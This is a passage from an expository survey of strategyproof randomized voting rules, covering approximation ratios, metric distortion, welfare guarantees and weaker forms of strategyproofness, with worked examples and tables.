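2. Choose ten voters whose ballots rarely decide the unilateral rules. We can always find ten who together decide at most 10% of the time.
3. Let each of the other 90 voters rank a different one of the other 90 candidates first. When one of these voters decides, at least one of the ten chosen candidates wins with probability at most 10%.
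4. Let the ten chosen voters all rank that candidate first.

This candidate now has ten first places, and no other candidate has more than one. But the rule elects this candidate with probability at most 20%, so the winner's expected score is at most 2.8, or 28% of the highest score. In general, the proof limits the ratio of the expected score to the highest score to at most 3/√m.

For Borda scores with m ≥ 4 candidates, the randomised Borda rule has a ratio of at least m/(2(m − 1)), which is slightly above 1/2 when m is large. The random-pair rule achieves the same ratio for Copeland scores.

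Procaccia uses a minimax argument to show that no strategyproof lottery achieves a much better Borda score. He draws a profile at random from a distribution on which every unilateral rule and every duple rule does badly on average, instead of building a bad profile for each rule. Any mixture of these rules then also does badly on average, so it must do badly on at least one profile.

Suppose there are 100 candidates and 99 voters. We pick one candidate at random as the star and put the star in a random place among the top ten on each ballot. The other candidates rotate through the remaining places. The star gets at least 90 points per ballot, and everyone else averages at most 50. A unilateral rule uses only one ballot, and each of that ballot's top ten is equally likely to be the star, so the rule elects the star with probability at most 10%. For a duple rule, the probability is at most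 2%, because only two candidates can win. The expected ratio is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 50/90 = 0.6. This bound falls towards 1/2 as the number of candidates grows.

Maximin scores are the hardest to approximate, because a candidate's score is the number of votes they get in their worst pairwise contest, which can depend on a single opponent. Procaccia uses the same kind of random profile but places the star anywhere in the top half of each ballot. The star then scores at least 50, while every other candidate scores at most 1 because they rank below some opponent on all but one ballot. Unilateral and duple rules each elect the star with probability at most 2%.

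For 100 candidates, these arguments give the following ratios. Each limit holds for the number of voters used in its proof.

| Score | Drawing lots | Best guarantee from the rules above | Limit for any strategyproof rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1% | 18.2% | 28% |
| Borda | 50% | 50.5% | 60% |
| Copeland | 50% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Maximin | 1% | nothing useful | 4% |

These limits depend on the strict definition of strategyproofness. In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) count a lie as successful only if it benefits the voter under every utility function that fits their ranking. Lotteries that meet this weaker standard can approximate the plurality and Copeland rules arbitrarily closely.

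### What a ratio of one half is worth

Drawing a candidate by lot is enough to get at least half of the best Borda score on average, because the average candidate gets (m − 1)/2 points per ballot and nobody can get more than m − 1. If we count only the points above the average, drawing lots scores zero. In its worst case, the randomised Borda rule covers 1/(m − 1) of the distance from the average score to the best one, which is a third with four candidates and about 1% with 100.

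The ratio also depends on how we express the score. Under veto, a candidate gets a point from every voter who does not rank them last. In a large field, most candidates score close to the maximum, so a strategyproof rule can get a ratio close to 1. But the veto winner is also the candidate with the fewest last places, so we could count those instead. If one candidate has a single last place and the others have dozens, a rule that usually elects one of the others does very badly by this count, even though its ratio in points is high.

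Procaccia recognises these problems and concludes that it is hard to present the results as a way around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. He defends the rules by pointing to virtues the ratio does not capture. They respond to the ballots, and the random-pair rule never elects a candidate who loses every pairwise vote. He also found that a strategyproof rule can sometimes beat drawing lots by a fixed margin. Under his version of the score for the Bucklin rule, which favours candidates whom a majority of voters rank high, drawing lots guarantees a ratio of 1/4 and a strategyproof rule can guarantee at least 13/48.

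### Measuring the distance to a clear winner

Another approach measures a candidate's distance from winning, which is how much a profile would have to change before that candidate became the obvious winner. Service and Adams (2012), in *Strategyproof Approximations of Distance Rationalizable Voting Rules*, divide the expected distance for the elected candidate by the smallest distance for any candidate. A perfect rule has a ratio of 1, and higher ratios are worse.

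For plurality, one natural distance is the number of ballots we must change to make a candidate everyone's first choice. The plurality winner needs the fewest changes. By this measure, uniform random dictatorship is never worse than 2 − 2/n, and no strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. To see why, suppose the leader has f first places out of n, with f below n. The leader wins with probability f/n and needs n − f changes, while any other possible winner needs at most n − 1. The ratio is therefore at most

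f/n + ((n − f)/n) × (n − 1)/(n − f) = (f + n − 1)/n,

which is at most 2 − 2/n because f is at most n − 1.

The distance ratio makes random dictatorship look far better than Procaccia's ratio does. In his profile with 100 voters and 100 candidates, the leader has ten first places and 90 others have one each. Random dictatorship gets, on average, only 19% of the best plurality score. But the leader is 90 ballots away from unanimity and the other possible winners are 99 away, so the distance ratio is 1.09, close to the perfect value of 1.

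We could also define an obvious winner as someone with more than half of the first places. The plurality winner is again the candidate who needs the fewest changes, but random dictatorship can do much worse by this measure. Suppose a has 50 of 100 first places and ten other candidates have five each. Then a needs one more first place for a majority, and each of the others needs 46. Random dictatorship elects a half the time, so its ratio is 23.5, compared with 1.45 under the unanimity measure. Service and Adams show that under the majority measure, the worst-case ratio of every strategyproof rule grows at least in proportion to the number of voters.

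The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two rules. Service and Adams measure a candidate's distance from winning under Borda by the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to put that candidate first on every ballot. By this measure, random dictatorship has a ratio of at most about m, and no strategyproof rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The randomised Borda rule follows the Borda scores directly, yet its ratio can grow in proportion to nm, which is no better in order of magnitude than drawing lots. When voters almost agree, randomised Borda still gives a substantial chance to candidates near the bottom of nearly every ballot, whereas random dictatorship elects only candidates who are someone's favourite.

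The results for rules based on pairwise majorities are as poor as Procaccia's. The Dodgson rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps to become the Condorcet winner, and maximin elects the one who needs the fewest added voters. For both, the ratio of any strategyproof rule can grow at least in proportion to the number of voters, even if we consider only profiles without a Condorcet winner.

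Random dictatorship also does well when judged by voters' expected welfare rather than by comparison with another voting rule. *Optimal Voting* (2026) shows that it gives the highest expected welfare of any point-voting rule if voters' utilities are independent of one another and favour no candidate in advance.

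## What strategyproofness costs in voters' welfare

Because rankings do not show how strong preferences are, a rule that uses only rankings can fail to elect the candidate who is best for the voters as a group, even if everyone votes honestly. Requiring strategyproofness may reduce welfare further. To separate the two losses, we can compare the best strategyproof rule with the best manipulable rule that uses the same ballots.

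### Costs as distances

Suppose voters and candidates are points in a space, and voters rank nearer candidates higher. The space can have any shape, as long as a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). The rule receives only the rankings, so its distortion is the largest possible ratio, over all positions that fit the rankings, of the winner's total distance from the voters to the smallest total distance of any candidate. If the rule chooses the winner by lottery, the ratio uses the winner's expected total distance.

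No rule without chance can have a distortion below 3. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, illustrates this with two voters and two candidates. The first voter prefers a and the second prefers b. If a and b are two units apart, the costs could be:

| Position of first voter | Position of second voter | Total cost of a | Total cost of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a | Halfway between a and b | 1 | 3 |
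| Halfway between a and b | At b | 3 | 1 |

The ballots are the same in both cases, so whichever candidate the rule elects may have a total distance from the voters three times the other's. A coin toss has an expected total distance of 2 in both cases, for a ratio of 2, and no other lottery has a better guarantee on these ballots. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a deterministic rule that guarantees a ratio of at most 3 with any number of candidates. The Copeland rule only guarantees at most 5.

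### The guarantee of random dictatorship

Anshelevich and Postl (2015) proved in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* that uniform random dictatorship with n voters has a distortion of at most 3 − 2/n. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let x be the best candidate, d(i) the distance from voter i to x, and D the sum of these distances. Suppose the rule draws voter i.

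- The winner is voter i's favourite, so it is at most d(i) from voter i and at most 2d(i) from x.
- Every other voter j is at most d(j) + 2d(i) from the winner.
- The winner's total cost is therefore at most D + 2(n − 1)d(i).

Each voter has a 1/n chance of being drawn, so the expected total cost is at most D + 2(n − 1)D/n, which equals (3 − 2/n)D.

An election with 100 voters shows that this bound is exact. Suppose a and b are again two units apart, 99 voters stand at a, and one stands halfway between a and b and ranks b first. The voters' total distance is 1 from a and 199 from b. Random dictatorship elects a with probability 0.99, so the expected total distance from the winner is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.98.

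### Why no other strategyproof rule does better

If all voters are located at candidate x, their total distance to x is zero, so a rule that gives any candidate elsewhere a chance of winning has an infinite ratio. A rule with finite distortion must therefore elect x with certainty whenever every voter ranks x first. This holds however the voters rank the other candidates, because those candidates could all be equally far from x, and each voter could break the ties differently.

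So finite distortion requires unanimity. By the random dictatorship theorem, a strategyproof and unanimous rule for three or more candidates must be a random dictatorship. The theorem assumes that every profile is possible, and Anshelevich and Postl note that distances do not rule any out. For example, the distances from voters to candidates can take any values between 1 and 2, because every detour is then at least 2 long. These distances also allow any relative strengths of preference, as the definition of strategyproofness requires.

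The randomised Borda rule and the random-pair rule therefore have unlimited distortion, since both can elect someone other than a unanimous favourite. Among random dictatorships, equal weights are best. Suppose a voter with probability p of being drawn is halfway between a and b, and everyone else is at a. The ratio is then 1 + 2(n − 1)p. At least one voter has a probability of 1/n or more, so every random dictatorship has a distortion of at least 3 − 2/n.

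An ordinary dictatorship has p = 1 and a distortion of 2n − 1, or 199 with 100 voters. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) uses a similar argument, based on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, for placing two facilities. It also finds a ratio of 2n − 1 for strategyproof rules that don't use randomness.

With only two candidates, requiring strategyproofness does not worsen the best achievable distortion. Anshelevich and Postl show that electing each candidate with probability proportional to the square of their votes achieves the best possible distortion, 2. The rule is strategyproof for two candidates because an extra vote always helps the candidate who receives it. In the election with 99 voters at a, its ratio is only 1.02. With three or more candidates, the same rule is unanimous but not a random dictatorship, so it is manipulable.

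### How much better manipulable rules can do

For years, nobody knew of a lottery with a guarantee below 3 for all electorates. Charikar and colleagues found one in 2024, with a distortion of 2.753. In August 2026, Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, and *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) independently reached 2.5 by tossing a coin between two lotteries:

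- The maximal lottery comes from a game in which two players each name a candidate and a randomly drawn voter picks the winner. The lottery is an optimal random strategy for this game.
- The veto lottery starts by giving each candidate a score equal to their share of first places. Voters then steadily reduce the score of their least favourite candidate who still has points. A candidate's chance is proportional to their average score during this process.

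The maximal lottery has a better guarantee when voters disagree widely. When voters largely agree, their vetoes quickly eliminate bad candidates. In the election with 99 voters at a, the combined rule elects b with a probability of about 1 in 20,000, and its ratio is 1.01.

Later rules generalise the maximal lottery. A lottery is a stable k-lottery if, when k candidates are drawn from it independently, a random voter prefers any given candidate to the best of the k with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Shah lets k vary at random and reaches a distortion of 2.1441. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) generalises the rule further and reaches 2.1248. Both papers relied heavily on AI models for their proofs. No lottery based on rankings can guarantee less than about 2.1126, so little room for improvement remains.

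With three or more candidates, the best guarantees are:

| Type of rule | Strategyproof | Manipulable rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Without chance | 2n − 1 | 3 |
| With chance | 3 − 2/n | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

In a large electorate, strategyproofness therefore raises the best guaranteed ratio for lotteries by 41% or 42%. Without chance, the increase has no limit.

Collecting more information would not remove the incentive problem. *On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) studies rules that ask voters for their exact positions. If voters are honest, such a rule can always elect the best candidate, for a ratio of 1, but a strategyproof rule cannot guarantee a ratio below 2. With two candidates, a voter only wants the nearer one to have the highest possible chance of winning, so a voter almost halfway between them would never admit to a weak preference if this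 reduced that chance.

### Utilities from 0 to 1

The distance model puts all voters' costs on a common scale, so without it we need another way to compare voters. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen rescale each voter's utilities so that the favourite is worth 1 and the last choice 0. They then divide the winner's expected total utility by the highest total of any candidate. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and lower ratios are worse. Range voting achieves 1 with honest ballots.

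With three candidates, we can examine the effects of rankings and incentives separately. For the effect of rankings, take the majority cycle and suppose the voters have these utilities, rounded to whole numbers:

| Voter's ranking | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Any lottery gives at least one candidate a chance of 1/3 or less. Since the cycle is symmetric, that candidate could be the one with a total of 2. The expected total is then at most 4/3, so no rule based on rankings, even a manipulable one, can guarantee more than 2/3 of the best total. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found that the random-pair rule, which is strategyproof, achieves exactly 2/3 with three voters and three candidates. Strategyproofness therefore causes no loss in this case beyond the loss from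 using rankings.

To isolate the effect of incentives, suppose voters report their utilities directly:

| Voter | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a rule guarantees 94% of the highest possible total utility. It must then elect a with probability at least 54%, so voter 1's expected utility is at most 0.838. If voter 1 claims that a is worth almost nothing, b appears to be the best candidate. To keep its guarantee, the rule must then choose a lottery that gives voter 1 a true expected utility of at least 0.88. Voter 1 therefore gains by lying, so no strategyproof rule can guarantee 94%, even if it uses voters' utilities.

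With three candidates and many voters, the best strategyproof rule based on rankings guarantees between 0.616 and 0.641 of the maximum welfare. The rule that achieves 0.616 is mostly a mixture of random dictatorship and a random choice between one voter's top two candidates. Copying the three ballots of the cycle shows that manipulable rules based on rankings cannot guarantee more than 2/3 in larger electorates either, so strategyproofness lowers the guarantee by at most about 8%.

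Using utilities helps slightly. Feige and Tennenholtz devised a lottery that draws one voter and asks for the value, v, of their second choice. It elects the voter's first, second and third choices with these probabilities:

(4 − v²)/6, (1 + 2v)/6 and (1 − v)²/6.

If the second choice is really worth u and the voter reports v, the voter's expected utility is (4 − v² + u + 2uv)/6. This is highest when v = u, so the voter does best by reporting honestly. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen combine this lottery with random dictatorship to guarantee 0.66, more than any strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee.

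### Many candidates

The guarantees become much weaker as the number of candidates, m, grows. Random dictatorship and drawing lots both guarantee a ratio of about 1/m, and the random-pair rule only about 1/m². The random-pair rule does badly when, for example, just under half of the voters love x and rank y last, an equal number love y and rank x last, and the few remaining voters rank both at the bottom. Both x and y lose to every other candidate, so the rule elects one of them only if it draws exactly that pair. With ten candidates, there is a 1 in 45 chance of this, whereas random dictatorship almost always elects x or y.

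Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on the 1/m guarantee with a rule that usually elects a random candidate but sometimes elects one of the top √m candidates on a random ballot. It guarantees 0.37/m^(3/4). They also prove that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than 5/m^(2/3) when m is at least 20 and there are enough voters. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) gives a rule that matches this limit up to a constant factor.

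The proof of the limit uses a candidate z with strong but scattered support. For example, suppose there are 1,001 candidates and 1,100 voters:

- 1,000 voters each like a different candidate, and rank z last.
- The other 100 voters each like ten candidates and z, whom they rank eleventh. No two of these voters share any of the ten.

Voters value the candidates they like at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. The total value for z is about 100, and no other candidate's total is more than about 2. We can assume that the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. A point-voting rule gives eleventh place a probability of at most 1/11 and last place at most 1/1,001, so z wins less than 1% of the time. A supporting-size rule can elect z only if it draws z, which happens 0.2% of the time. Any mixture of the two therefore has an expected total below 3, which is less than 3% of the best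 possible total.

Manipulable rules can guarantee about 1/(2√m) of the best candidate's average utility, w. One such rule tosses a coin to choose between drawing lots and a stable k-lottery, with k = √m. Since a random voter rarely prefers the best candidate to the best of k draws, w is at most √m times the stable lottery's average utility, plus 1/√m. Drawing lots gives an average utility of at least 1/m, so the extra 1/√m is at most √m times that amount. Adding the two parts shows that w is at most 2√m times the rule's average utility. The advantage over strategyproof rules grows at least in proportion to m^(1/6), a factor that only about triples when the number of candidates grows 1,000-fold.

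### A different scale changes the cost

We could instead scale each voter's utilities to add up to 1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale to calculate exact results for small elections. The table gives the worst-case ratio of the best total utility to the rule's expected total, so lower numbers are better. The harmonic rule is a point-voting rule with weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

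| Rule | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule based on rankings | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |
| Best point-voting rule | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Harmonic | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Randomised Borda | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Uniform random dictatorship | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |

All the point-voting rules here are strategyproof. The best of them comes within 2% of the limit for three candidates, 5% for four and 7.5% for five. Deterministic scoring rules do far worse, even though they are manipulable.

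The cost of strategyproofness also stays small with many candidates. If a voter's utilities add up to 1, the candidate in place r is worth at most 1/r. The harmonic rule therefore elects a candidate with average utility w with a probability of at least w/H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Drawing lots gives an average utility of 1/m. A coin toss between the two rules gives at least

w²/(2H) + 1/(2m) ≥ w/√(mH).

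The worst-case ratio is thus at most √(mH), or about 23 with 100 candidates. Ebadian and colleagues report that no point-voting rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and that the best manipulable rules achieve a ratio of order √m. The two ratios are close because H grows only logarithmically with m.

### What the worst case hides

A high ratio does not always mean a large loss. Random dictatorship has a ratio of 2.98 when 99 of the 100 voters stand at a, but the average voter's expected cost rises by only 0.02. If 50 voters stand at a and the other 50 stand halfway between a and b and favour b, the ratio is 2, but the average expected cost rises by 0.5.

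Voting rules with similar guarantees can also perform very differently in ordinary elections. Cai, Frank and colleagues note that a Condorcet winner has at most three times the social cost of the best candidate, which is nearly the same guarantee as random dictatorship's. But in the German survey data, Condorcet-Hare elected the best candidate almost twice as often as random dictatorship.

The worst cases often involve voters who barely prefer their first choice to the best candidate. Anshelevich and Postl therefore consider voters whose distance to their first choice is at most a fraction α of the distance to their second. Random dictatorship then has a distortion of at most 2 + α − 2/n, which is below 2 when every voter stands exactly at their favourite (α = 0). *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) instead treats each ranking as a random draw that depends on the voter's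 utilities. It averages over the possible ballots, so a single unlikely profile does not determine a rule's distortion.

Expected cost also doesn't show how bad an unlucky draw can be. With 99 of the 100 voters at a, random dictatorship has a 1% chance of electing a candidate whose cost is 199 times that of the best one. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that every candidate a maximal lottery can elect has a cost less than 8.124 times that of the best, however large the electorate.

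## Better winners from weaker forms of strategyproofness

Under full strategyproofness, no voter can gain anything by lying, whatever utilities fit their ranking and however others vote. Relaxing any one of these three requirements allows much better winners. But voters know their own utilities, so some may then have good reason to lie.

### Allowing small gains

Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) calls a rule ε-strategyproof if no false ballot can raise a voter's expected utility by more than ε.

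This doesn't help deterministic rules. If a lie changes the winner from x to y, a voter who values y at nearly 1 and x at nearly 0 gains almost 1. The rules Lederer examined for choosing a full ranking also allow large gains.

With chance, we can imitate any deterministic rule. For each candidate x, let d(x) be the smallest number of ballots we would have to change to make x win under the original rule. The original winner has d(x) = 0. Birrell and Pass give each candidate the weight

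1 − ξd(x), or zero if this is negative, where ξ = ε/(m(m + 1 + ε)),

and elect each candidate with probability proportional to weight. One ballot changes d(x) by at most 1, so it changes each weight by at most ξ. The weights add up to at least 1, because the original winner has a weight of 1. It follows that one ballot changes each candidate's probability by at most ε/m, and so changes a voter's expected utility by at most ε.

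A candidate can win only if d(x) is below 1/ξ. With three candidates and ε = 0.001, this limit is about 12,000 ballots. Under plurality, moving one ballot from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two votes, so in an election with 100 million voters, a candidate who leads by just over 24,000 votes is certain to win. If the original rule is Condorcet-consistent, a candidate who would remain the Condorcet winner after any 12,000 ballots were changed is also certain to win. By contrast, no fully strategyproof rule can guarantee the Condorcet winner of three candidates more than a 2/3 chance of winning.

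The method is useless in small elections when ε is this small. With 100 voters, every weight is above 0.99, so the rule picks the winner almost at random.

Even in a large electorate, an ε-strategyproof rule cannot reliably elect the original rule's winner when the result is close. Suppose it elects that winner with probability at least p in every profile. If the original rule is not a dictatorship and at least three candidates can win, then by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem some voter can lie and change the original rule's winner from x to a candidate y whom the voter prefers. Suppose this voter values y and everyone they rank above y at nearly 1, and everyone else at nearly 0. The voter's expected utility is at most about 1 − p from voting honestly and at least about p from lying, so ε must be at least about 2p − 1. With ε = 0.05, p cannot exceed 52.5%. Birrell and Pass prove a similar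 but looser limit, which is 70% for three candidates.

They also show that a close approximation of plurality needs an ε of at least order 1/n. To see why, suppose 100 voters have these rankings:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | a | b | c |
| 35 | b | a | c |
| 20 | c | b | a |

Under plurality, a wins, and b is five ballots from winning. If the 20 supporters of c all report b, c, a, then b wins and a is five ballots from winning. A rule that never elects a candidate five or more ballots from winning must elect a in the first case and b in the second. As the 20 voters change their ballots one at a time, a's chance of winning falls from 1 to 0, so at least one change lowers it by at least 5 percentage points. That change is worth about 0.05 to a voter who likes b almost as much as c. With n voters in the same proportions, the gain is at least about 5/n.

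One of Birrell and Pass's claims is too strong. They state that any rule with ε below 1/(nm³) must be a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, but their proof covers only evenly spaced utilities. A rule that uses plurality with probability one in a billion and random dictatorship otherwise has an ε of at most one billionth, yet it is not such a mixture.

Under Birrell and Pass's rule, no single ballot, honest or false, changes a voter's expected utility by more than ε. That may be too little to justify the effort of predicting other people's votes and finding the best lie. If so, it is also too little to justify a trip to the polling station. Someone who votes anyway, perhaps from a sense of duty, can often lie with little extra effort. If t voters lie together, each may gain up to tε, so with ε = 0.001 the guarantee puts no useful limit on the gains from a campaign that instructs 1,000 supporters.

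### Counting only unambiguous gains

Brandt and Lederer study a weak form of strategyproofness, which rules out a lie only if it helps the voter under every utility function that fits their ranking. A lie may still help under some of these utility functions if it hurts under others.

Many such rules work by giving each candidate a score and electing candidates with probability proportional to their scores. Suppose a voter moves y from just below x to just above it. Brandt and Lederer call a rule score-based if the scores always respond as follows:

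- The score of every third candidate stays the same.
- The score of y does not fall.
- If the score of y stays the same, so does the score of x.

At most one candidate may have an infinite score, and that candidate is certain to win. The last condition has some exceptions in this case.

Full strategyproofness would also require y to gain exactly what x loses. Without this requirement, a lie can change the total score. But when the scores are positive and finite, any lie that changes the lottery still hurts someone with the voter's ranking:

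- If the total rises, the voter's favourite has a lower chance of winning, because a lie cannot raise the favourite's score. This hurts a voter who cares mainly about the favourite.
- If the total falls, the voter's last choice has a higher chance, because a lie cannot lower the last choice's score. This hurts a voter who cares mainly about avoiding that candidate.
- If the total stays the same, consider the highest-ranked candidate whose score changes. That score must fall, so the voter has a lower chance of getting this candidate or a better one.

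Copeland scores satisfy the conditions, and so do Copeland scores raised to any positive power. Suppose four candidates have Copeland scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their chances are:

| Power | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 4 | 81/98 (82.7%) | 16/98 (16.3%) | 1/98 (1.0%) | 0 |
| 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.002% | 0 |

The first row is the random-pair rule, which gives a Condorcet winner the highest chance that full strategyproofness allows. With a high enough power, the leader's chance is as close to 1 as we like.

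Weak strategyproofness is even compatible with full Condorcet-consistency. The Condorcet rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws the winner uniformly from all the candidates. It is score-based, with an infinite score for a Condorcet winner and a score of 1 for everyone else. We can also check directly that no lie is an unambiguous gain:

- Suppose x is the Condorcet winner. A voter can stop x from winning only by moving another candidate above x, so x is not the voter's last choice. If the lie leads to a uniform draw, the last choice now has a chance. If it makes y the Condorcet winner instead, the voter must prefer x to y.
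- Suppose there is no Condorcet winner. A voter can create one, y, only by moving y above a candidate they like better. The voter's favourite then loses a 1/m chance of winning.

### Who can still gain from lying

Under the Condorcet rule, a voter who ranks a, b, c can still gain by swapping a and b to break a majority cycle, as in the earlier three-voter example. If a, b and c are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the voter, the uniform draw is worth 5/3 and the lie, which elects b, is worth 2. An adviser who knew only the ranking could not safely recommend the lie, because it would hurt some voters with that ranking, but this voter knows that they will benefit.

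The disadvantage that keeps a lie from counting as an unambiguous gain can also be tiny. Suppose 101 voters choose among three candidates, and each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to the 200th power of their number of first places. This rule is weakly strategyproof. If a and b have 50 first places each and the last voter prefers c to b and b to a, a truthful vote gives a and b almost exactly a 50% chance each. Ranking b first instead raises b's chance to 98%. If the voter values c at 1, b at 0.9 and a at 0, their expected utility rises from 0.45 to 0.88. The lie is still not an unambiguous gain, because it gives up c's chance of winning, which is less than one in 10³⁴⁰.

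### The limits of weak strategyproofness

Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof rule can be both Condorcet-consistent and ex post efficient. They have proved this for two important types of rule when there are at least five candidates:

- Even-chance rules choose a set of candidates and give each an equal chance. With an odd number of voters, at least five, no such rule has all three properties.
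- Pairwise rules use only the sizes of the pairwise majorities. If they are neutral, weakly strategyproof and defined for electorates of every size, they cannot be ex post efficient, even without the Condorcet requirement.

The proof for even-chance rules constructs a profile in which the rule must draw from a, b, c and e. If a voter with the ranking e, d, c, a, b submits a certain false ballot, the rule must draw from a, b, d and e instead. The lie replaces c with d, which this voter prefers, so the voter unambiguously gains.

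The conflict has little practical importance if near-efficiency is good enough. We can elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise pick a candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to a high power of the Copeland scores. A dominated candidate's Copeland score is always at least one lower than that of the candidate who dominates them, so with five candidates and a power of 50, their chance of winning is below one in a million. Under full strategyproofness, however, any nearly efficient rule must be nearly a random dictatorship.

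The situation is much worse if voters can be indifferent between candidates. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c, another ranks b, a, c, and a third likes a and b equally and c least. Then a and b tie, so the Condorcet rule picks one of the three candidates at random. If the third voter claims to prefer b to a, b becomes the Condorcet winner. That voter is then certain to get a favourite, instead of having a 2/3 chance, which is better for them under any utilities that fit their true preferences.

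When voters may report ties, no weakly strategyproof rule is Condorcet-consistent. With at least four voters and four candidates, no anonymous and neutral rule can be weakly strategyproof and also avoid every lottery for which some other lottery is unambiguously better for some voters and worse for none. The original computer-generated proof used 47 profiles, but Brandt and Lederer found one that needs only 13. They also show that with at least three voters and three candidates, the winner under an ex post efficient even-chance rule is always a favourite of one or two fixed voters.

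The one reasonable option left is random serial dictatorship, which puts the voters in a random order and lets each in turn keep only their favourites among the remaining candidates. It is ex post efficient but, like random dictatorship, may fail to elect a good compromise candidate.

### Protecting only some voters

In a 2025 paper, Lederer instead requires a rule to be strategyproof only for voters whose utility functions belong to a specified set. These voters can never gain by lying, but others may.

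One rule of this kind elects a candidate for certain if all but at most k voters rank that candidate first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Suppose there are 100 voters and k = 10. 89 voters rank x first, ten rank z first, and the last voter ranks y first, x second and z last. If the last voter is honest, x wins with probability 89%, y with 1% and z with 10%. If the last voter ranks x first instead, x wins for certain, so the lie gives up a 1% chance of y to avoid a 10% chance of z. Honesty is at least as good for this voter only if y's advantage over x is at least ten times x's advantage over z. If y is worth 1 and z is worth 0, this means x can be worth at most 1/11.

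Another rule elects any candidate with more than half of the first places. If there is none, it picks at random, with equal chances, among all candidates with at least one first place. However many voters there are, no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences if their second choice is worth no more to them than the average candidate. But without a majority, a candidate with a single supporter has the same chance as one with 49% support. Lederer proves that both rules are close to the best possible among rules that use only candidates' places on the ballots and elect any candidate who has nearly all the first places.

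Condorcet-consistency is usually still impossible under this weaker requirement. With three candidates, the Condorcet rule protects voters whose second choice is exactly halfway in utility between the other two, because a uniform draw is then worth the same to them as their second choice. With four or more candidates, no Condorcet-consistent rule protects voters with even a single pattern of utilities, such as 10, 6, 5 and 0 for their first, second, third and fourth choices. This impossibility holds when there are five, seven, or at least nine voters.

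The proof for this pattern uses a majority cycle among three candidates, with the fourth ranked third on every ballot. Each of the three voters can make their second choice the Condorcet winner by swapping their top two. To ensure that none of them gains by doing so, the lottery must be worth at least 6 to each voter, or 18 in total. But each candidate in the cycle is worth 10 + 6 + 0 = 16 to the three voters together, and the fourth candidate is worth 15, so no lottery can be worth 18. This argument fails if the second choice is worth much less. For that case, Lederer uses a different cycle, which some voter would gain by lying to create.

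Voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two candidates cause the most difficulty. Suppose the difference in utility between their first and second choices is 1% of the difference between their second and third. If an ex post efficient rule gives these voters no incentive to misreport, it cannot guarantee a candidate whom 90% of voters rank first more than a 92% chance of winning, compared with 90% under random dictatorship.

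Protected voters have the same reason to be honest as under full strategyproofness, whatever the others do, but unprotected voters may have none. A designer cannot tell from the rankings which voters are protected, and so would need separate evidence about how strongly people prefer their favourites.

### What voters believe about one another

We could also require only that an honest ballot maximize a voter's expected utility, given the voter's beliefs about the other ballots, for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking.

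Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, show that many rules meet this requirement if voters believe that all rankings are equally likely. Under plurality, for example, such a voter has no reason to think a second choice is more likely to be in contention than a favourite. But for almost all other beliefs in which votes are independent, dictatorships are the only deterministic rules that meet the requirement. Majumdar and Roy (2021), in *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, show that lotteries can do slightly better. With two voters, some anonymous and ex post efficient lotteries other than random dictatorships meet the requirement for typical independent beliefs.

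A designer may not know what voters believe, so the rule may have to work for many beliefs at once. Suppose each voter thinks the other ballots are independent draws from the same distribution, which could be any distribution. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) proves that a rule that is strategyproof for all such beliefs must be close to random dictatorship. The theorem covers anonymous rules for at least three candidates. It assumes only that each candidate wins with probability at least 1 − η in some profile where every voter ranks that candidate first. In every profile, each candidate's probability of winning must then be within a constant multiple of η of its probability under uniform random dictatorship, and the constant does not depend on the number of voters.

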